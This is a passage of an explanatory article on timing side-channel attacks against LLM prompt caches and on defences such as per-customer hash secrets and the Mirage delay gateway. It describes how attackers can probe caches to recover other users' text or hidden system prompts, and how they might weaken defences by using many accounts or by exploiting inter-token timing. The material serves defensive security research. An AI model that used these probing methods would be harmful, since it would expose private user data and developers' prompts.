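Because every later hash includes the first, two customers never get the same hash for any block, even if their prompts are identical. In Addagada's simulation, this reduced the attacks' success rate from 100 per cent to zero. Addagada points out that both figures follow from how the simulation works, so the security claim rests on the strength of the hash. Emptying the cache between sessions worked less well in the same simulation, where two attacks still succeeded 19.5 and 9.8 per cent of the time.

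This version gives up all sharing between customers, so Addagada also proposes adding the secret only at the first block that contains private text. For a prompt of 2,119 tokens, the first 2,000 of them shared by everyone, Addagada estimates that the first output token would arrive after 41.2 milliseconds, based on measurements of 149.6 without a cache and 32.8 with a full one. That keeps (149.6 − 41.2)/(149.6 − 32.8), or 93 per cent, of the time a full cache saves. With 1,500 shared tokens, the estimated share falls to 63 per cent. Nobody has measured this second version in a running system, and vLLM has no setting for choosing where to add the secret.

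Addagada argues that protecting the shared opening would gain nothing because it is the same for every customer. This is true for customers' own details, but the opening is often a developer's hidden system prompt. Song and colleagues designed their attack to steal such prompts, and an outsider could still probe for one if the opening were left unprotected.

Larger cache units add very little delay. Addagada's measurements imply that caching saves about 0.055 milliseconds per token, so recomputing up to 15 tokens adds less than a millisecond. As shown earlier, though, larger units protect free text much better than short fields in a known template.

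Developers who cannot change the serving software can control what comes first in a prompt. If prompts differ near the beginning, their users can share almost none of the cache. According to Addagada, two prompts that differ at token 5 share no blocks, while two that differ at token 1,990 share about 124. An application that sends all its users' documents through one account could therefore start each prompt with an unguessable code for that user, but it would lose the shared cache.

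### What Mirage proves and assumes

Mirage detects attackers by the many guesses they have to send with the same opening. It works as follows.

1. A gateway in front of the model counts how many different continuations each logged-in user sends after a sensitive opening. All anonymous users share one count.
2. The first continuation gets a reply at normal speed.
3. A second one soon afterwards triggers a lockdown.
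4. During the lockdown, the gateway holds each reply until about 97 per cent of recent uncached requests would have started theirs. It then delays every later token by the same amount.

The model itself runs at full speed and still uses the cache. Under high load with an 8-billion-parameter model, the server handled about 1.6 times as many requests as one with separate caches. The gateway also shuffles the replies to simultaneous probes, because some attacks use the order in which replies arrive.

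Delaying the whole reply matters because delaying only the first token would leave a strong signal. Without a defence, a classifier that used only the gaps after the first token could distinguish cache hits from misses with an AUROC of 0.90. The standard version of the defence added 35 milliseconds on average and left an AUROC of 0.53. Another version, which drew its delays from the natural distribution of uncached times, added only 10 milliseconds on average but left an AUROC of 0.67.

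*Mirage* proves a limit on what the attacker can learn under three assumptions. All the probes must count towards the same opening, which must already be in lockdown. Once the attacker knows when the first token arrived, the later gaps must reveal nothing more about the cache. And the distributions of first-token times for hits and misses must differ by at most δ, where 0 means they are identical and 1 means they never overlap. Each delayed probe then reveals at most δ bits. To recover a secret with H bits of uncertainty almost without error, the attacker needs at least

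N₁ + (H − N₁)/δ

probes, where N₁ is the number answered at full speed, each counted as revealing one bit.

The proof does not show that δ is small. The researchers estimated it at 0.06 from the AUROC of 0.53 (2 × 0.53 − 1). At that value, an attacker would need at least 132 probes to identify a word from 467 equally likely candidates (8.9 bits). But a classifier that used the gaps between tokens reached an AUROC of 0.63 on the 14-billion-parameter model, which by the same calculation gives δ = 0.26 and a minimum of only 31 probes. The attacks the researchers ran did much worse than these lower limits allow. With the defence in place, the success rate of the most successful attack fell from 92.4 to 0.2 per cent, and no attack succeeded more than 0.4 per cent of the time.

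The free first probe is a more serious limitation. One probe is enough to check whether a particular account number is in the cache, though it hardly helps an attacker who has to guess unknown text. An attacker with 50 registered accounts would get 50 free probes, since each logged-in user has a separate count. The provider can remove the free probe, but then every sensitive request takes about 417 milliseconds to start instead of 150.

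Ordinary users may also trigger the delay. Under the default settings, a doctor who asks two different questions about the same patient record within a minute would get the second answer late. The researchers measured the delay for a user's first visit, so they probably underestimate it for people who work with the same sensitive document all day.

Mirage hides only timing, so it cannot help if the service also reports how many tokens came from the cache.

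Semantic caches match questions by meaning, so adding a secret to a hash does not stop similar questions from matching. Addagada therefore recommends a separate index for each customer. *Mirage* describes a different defence, which counts how many different subjects a user asks about in quick succession and delays replies once the count becomes suspicious. In tests on a collection of 40 medical topics, attackers choosing among ten topics identified the right one 96 to 99 per cent of the time without the defence. With it, they succeeded 4 to 13 per cent of the time, close to the 10 per cent expected from guessing.
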